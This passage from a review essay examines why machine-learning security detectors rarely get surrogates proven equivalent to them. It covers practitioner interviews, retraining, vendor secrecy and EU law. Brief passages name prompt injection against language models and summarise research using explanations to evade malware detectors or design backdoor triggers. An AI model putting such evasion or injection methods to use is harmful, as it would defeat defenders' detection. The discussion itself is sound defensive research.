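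The low figure for robustness matters because the argument for equivalence depends on an attacker who looks for rare disagreements between the surrogate and the detector. If few customers ask how a detector performs against such an attacker, a vendor has little commercial reason to rule out those disagreements.

Ten of the 18 practitioners said they would use explanations to judge whether a model was correct, and nine wanted help understanding the attack. One manager compared a machine learning alert to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do. Participants wanted to know which addresses or ports to block and how colleagues had handled similar events.

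One engineer also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. An analyst suggested warning users that the tool could be mistaken. Another participant had never met anyone who acted on an alert without investigating it first. Where teams work this way, a person may still catch a wrong explanation, which makes a proof seem less urgent.

Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their small sample, which included nobody from mainland China or the European Economic Area. They showed participants four kinds of explanation: important features, confidence scores, similar examples and an object's history. None was a surrogate, so the interviews don't show whether practitioners would value an equivalent one.

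Other studies from that period found similar usability problems. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020), six US Navy analysts did not clearly understand how two tools produced their scores, so they mistrusted or misused the tools. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres. One said he could not have much respect for an alarm if the tool did not show what had triggered it. Many of the "false positives" were correct detections of harmless conditions, such as an outdated version of Java that a company had chosen to keep.

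### Newer studies of practitioners

Later papers still found problems with the form of explanations. *More Questions than Answers* (2024), a case study of a tool that classifies source code, found that people with little AI expertise struggled to interpret the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME. Analysts needed simpler, higher-level explanations that interrupted their work as little as possible. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists formats that don't match security concepts and weak integration with other tools among the most persistent barriers. An equivalent surrogate could still have both faults.

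The largest change is that practitioners' concern has shifted from false alarms to attacks that a team misses because it relies too much on a language model. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found this shift in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, through interviews about language models with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

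The interviewers included over-reliance among the five risks they asked participants to discuss, which may have made it more prominent. They didn't include attacks on the models themselves, but participants kept raising them. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. This suggests that participants were more concerned about attackers than those in the earlier interviews, although the two studies asked different questions about different tools.

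Greater concern may not lead to stricter checks. Participants told Thurner and colleagues that competitive pressure left them few alternatives to adopting language models, and nobody has come close to proving equivalence for these models.

### Obstacles that better tools could reduce

Cybersecurity often lacks labeled data. According to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, an experienced analyst may need hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, while a radiologist may label a scan in 1 to 16 minutes. Skilled analysts can still disagree about the correct label, and copyright prevents researchers from sharing collections of ordinary commercial software.

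Without reliable answers, a detector's accuracy is hard to measure, but a proof of equivalence is still possible. A solver checks only whether the surrogate's verdicts match the detector's, not whether they are right. The lack of reliable answers becomes a problem later, when an expert has to judge whether the surrogate's rules make sense.

Nobody can define malicious traffic as precisely as a pole staying upright, which was a property verified for VIPER's trees. Security teams therefore have fewer properties to check on a surrogate, so an equivalent surrogate is less useful to them. They do have some, such as the source-port property and the five that Chen and colleagues wrote for spam accounts.

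The team also has to state the domain of the proof. For network traffic, it can start from the rules of each protocol. Program files are harder because operating systems often depart from the published file format, and malware authors exploit the differences. A domain limited to files that obey the published format would leave out some real malware. Better tools could help a team write and test these rules, but they can't supply an exact definition of malice.

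**Inputs can be very large.** A video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, while the 1.28 million images in ImageNet, a standard image recognition dataset, take up only 17 gigabytes after resizing. Malware authors sometimes pad their files to make analysis harder. Even nPrintML's 4,480 packet-header features, if each can be 0, 1 or missing, allow 3⁴⁴⁸⁰ possible inputs, a number with 2,138 digits.

No one could test every possible input, but a solver can reason instead about the cells into which a tree ensemble divides the input space. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool took milliseconds to prove an explanation correct for a detector with 478 features, although equivalence is much harder to prove. Many detectors use fewer than 100 flow features, and some use only a dozen. Input size can explain why nobody has an equivalent surrogate for a neural network that reads whole programs, but it is a weak explanation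 for why a small forest trained on flow records lacks one too.

**Frequent retraining.** One manager told Mink and colleagues that a detection rule lasts 30 to 90 days and a machine learning model perhaps 90 days to six months. Retraining produces a new model, so the old model's proof of equivalence no longer applies.

Even a slow proof of equivalence could be worthwhile for a model that lasts 90 days. FIPE took about 75 minutes to find the smallest equivalent ensemble for one dataset, which is less than 0.1% of 90 days. The larger burden may be expert review, because an expert who found no fault in the last surrogate has to read a new one when the model is replaced.

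*IDSForge* automates much of the update. When operators confirm too many false alarms for a server, the system turns that server's rules back into ranges and generates artificial benign flows from them. It retrains the neural network on these flows and the false alarms, then produces new rules. The paper proves that an update does not discard previously learned rules. Compiling all 15,850 rules for the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset took 0.8 seconds, but an engineer would need much longer to read the new rules after an update.

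The computing costs that worry practitioners are mostly those of training models and explaining alerts. A developer told Mink and colleagues that a smaller company could not spend $1 million on computing to build one large model. A detector in use may have to process billions of items a day, so a slow explainer can hold up an investigation. Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC partly to avoid this delay, and it cut explanation time by a factor of 3 to 10 on average.

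A proof of equivalence, by contrast, is needed only once for each version of a model, before deployment. A surrogate that then replaces the detector may even save time. In Suricata, *IDSForge*'s rules handled 7.8 gigabits of traffic per second, with a median delay of 3.1 microseconds per packet. For the small forests in published tests, the computation required is therefore a poor explanation for why equivalence is rarely established. Nobody has shown how much the computation would grow for a large commercial detector.

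Expertise may be scarcer than computing power. The same developer said that few people understand both security and machine learning. A team that wanted to prove equivalence would also need someone who knew formal methods, unless a tool could run the proof.

### Obstacles that depend on incentives

A designer with a fast solver and a suitable detector could still have little reason to use them. Nadeem and colleagues found that security researchers rely heavily on performance measures such as the F1 score to verify models. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In their own tutorial, removing the spurious features lowered the detector's balanced accuracy, so a researcher competing on that score would have done better not to look for them.

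Some researchers now report more than accuracy. Shreekumar and colleagues, for example, also measured the fidelity, sparsity, stability and speed of XSEC's explanations. Better explanations score higher on these measures, but a designer can score well on all of them without proving agreement on every input.

Vendors have a stronger reason to avoid equivalent surrogates, because they treat their newest detection methods as a competitive advantage and tend to share only older or partial versions with outsiders. Practitioners told Alahmadi and colleagues that commercial tools are often closed, and that an alert may come with only a one-sentence description because the logic behind it is proprietary. A customer who can only query a detector can test it on samples, but this cannot prove equivalence.

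The vendor has full access to its own model, so secrecy doesn't prevent it from attempting a proof. Secrecy becomes a problem when the vendor has to show the result to someone else, because a customer who received an equivalent surrogate would have a working copy of the detector. A rough explanation reveals much less. One manager told Mink and colleagues that explanations could leak intellectual property, and suggested giving customers different levels of access depending on how much the vendor trusted them. A vendor could similarly show the full surrogate to an independent assessor and only selected explanations to customers.

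### Fear of helping attackers

Explanations can help attackers, as several studies surveyed by Nadeem and colleagues show. Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a few bytes in a malware file's header that they could change to evade detection. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to design backdoor triggers for malware detectors, and their attacks succeeded up to three times as often as attacks using a simpler method without explanations.

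An equivalent surrogate would be more useful to an attacker than either kind of explanation. The attacker could test thousands of alterations to a file on the surrogate without sending anything to the defender, and any alteration that succeeded would also work on the real detector, as long as the altered file stayed within the domain.

This is a good reason to keep an equivalent surrogate secret, but the designer can still make one and inspect it internally. There is also little evidence that this fear guides what companies do. The disclosure worry that Mink and colleagues report concerned intellectual property, and one researcher they interviewed thought attackers could already work out a set of rules by sending enough traffic.

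### Laws, contracts and accreditation

Some legal and contractual duties encourage explanations, but they don't require anyone to prove that an explanation matches the model. Nadeem and colleagues report that courts do not accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case. They also note that some analysts are contractually required to review every alert. Both duties fall on an analyst, who can meet them by examining the underlying evidence.

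The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Neither provision sets a minimum fidelity or requires equivalence. Many security detectors may not count as high-risk. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

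The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, applies more directly to security products. It places intrusion detection and prevention systems in a class that requires outside assessment, and its main obligations take effect in December 2027. Its requirements cover the product's own security, including known vulnerabilities, default settings and updates. A vendor could meet them without explaining any of the product's verdicts. National rules and individual purchasing contracts may require more.

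The lack of an authority can also discourage the use of machine learning. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that adoption of such tools was low, for example on government networks, partly because no accreditation body existed to attest that a model's design was correct. Only 2 of the 20 practitioners in their survey used AI or machine learning tools for security monitoring. If a government buyer accepted certificates from an independent assessor, vendors would have a commercial reason to seek them.

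A certificate of this kind would not have to involve equivalence. Even in aviation, which has a powerful regulator, EASA doesn't ask in its guidance for explainers equivalent to their models. An assessor of security products could ask for proofs of a few properties, or for a detector simple enough to inspect. Even without a certificate, a vendor might choose a simple detector if its readable rules also ran quickly in software that security teams already use, as with *IDSForge*.
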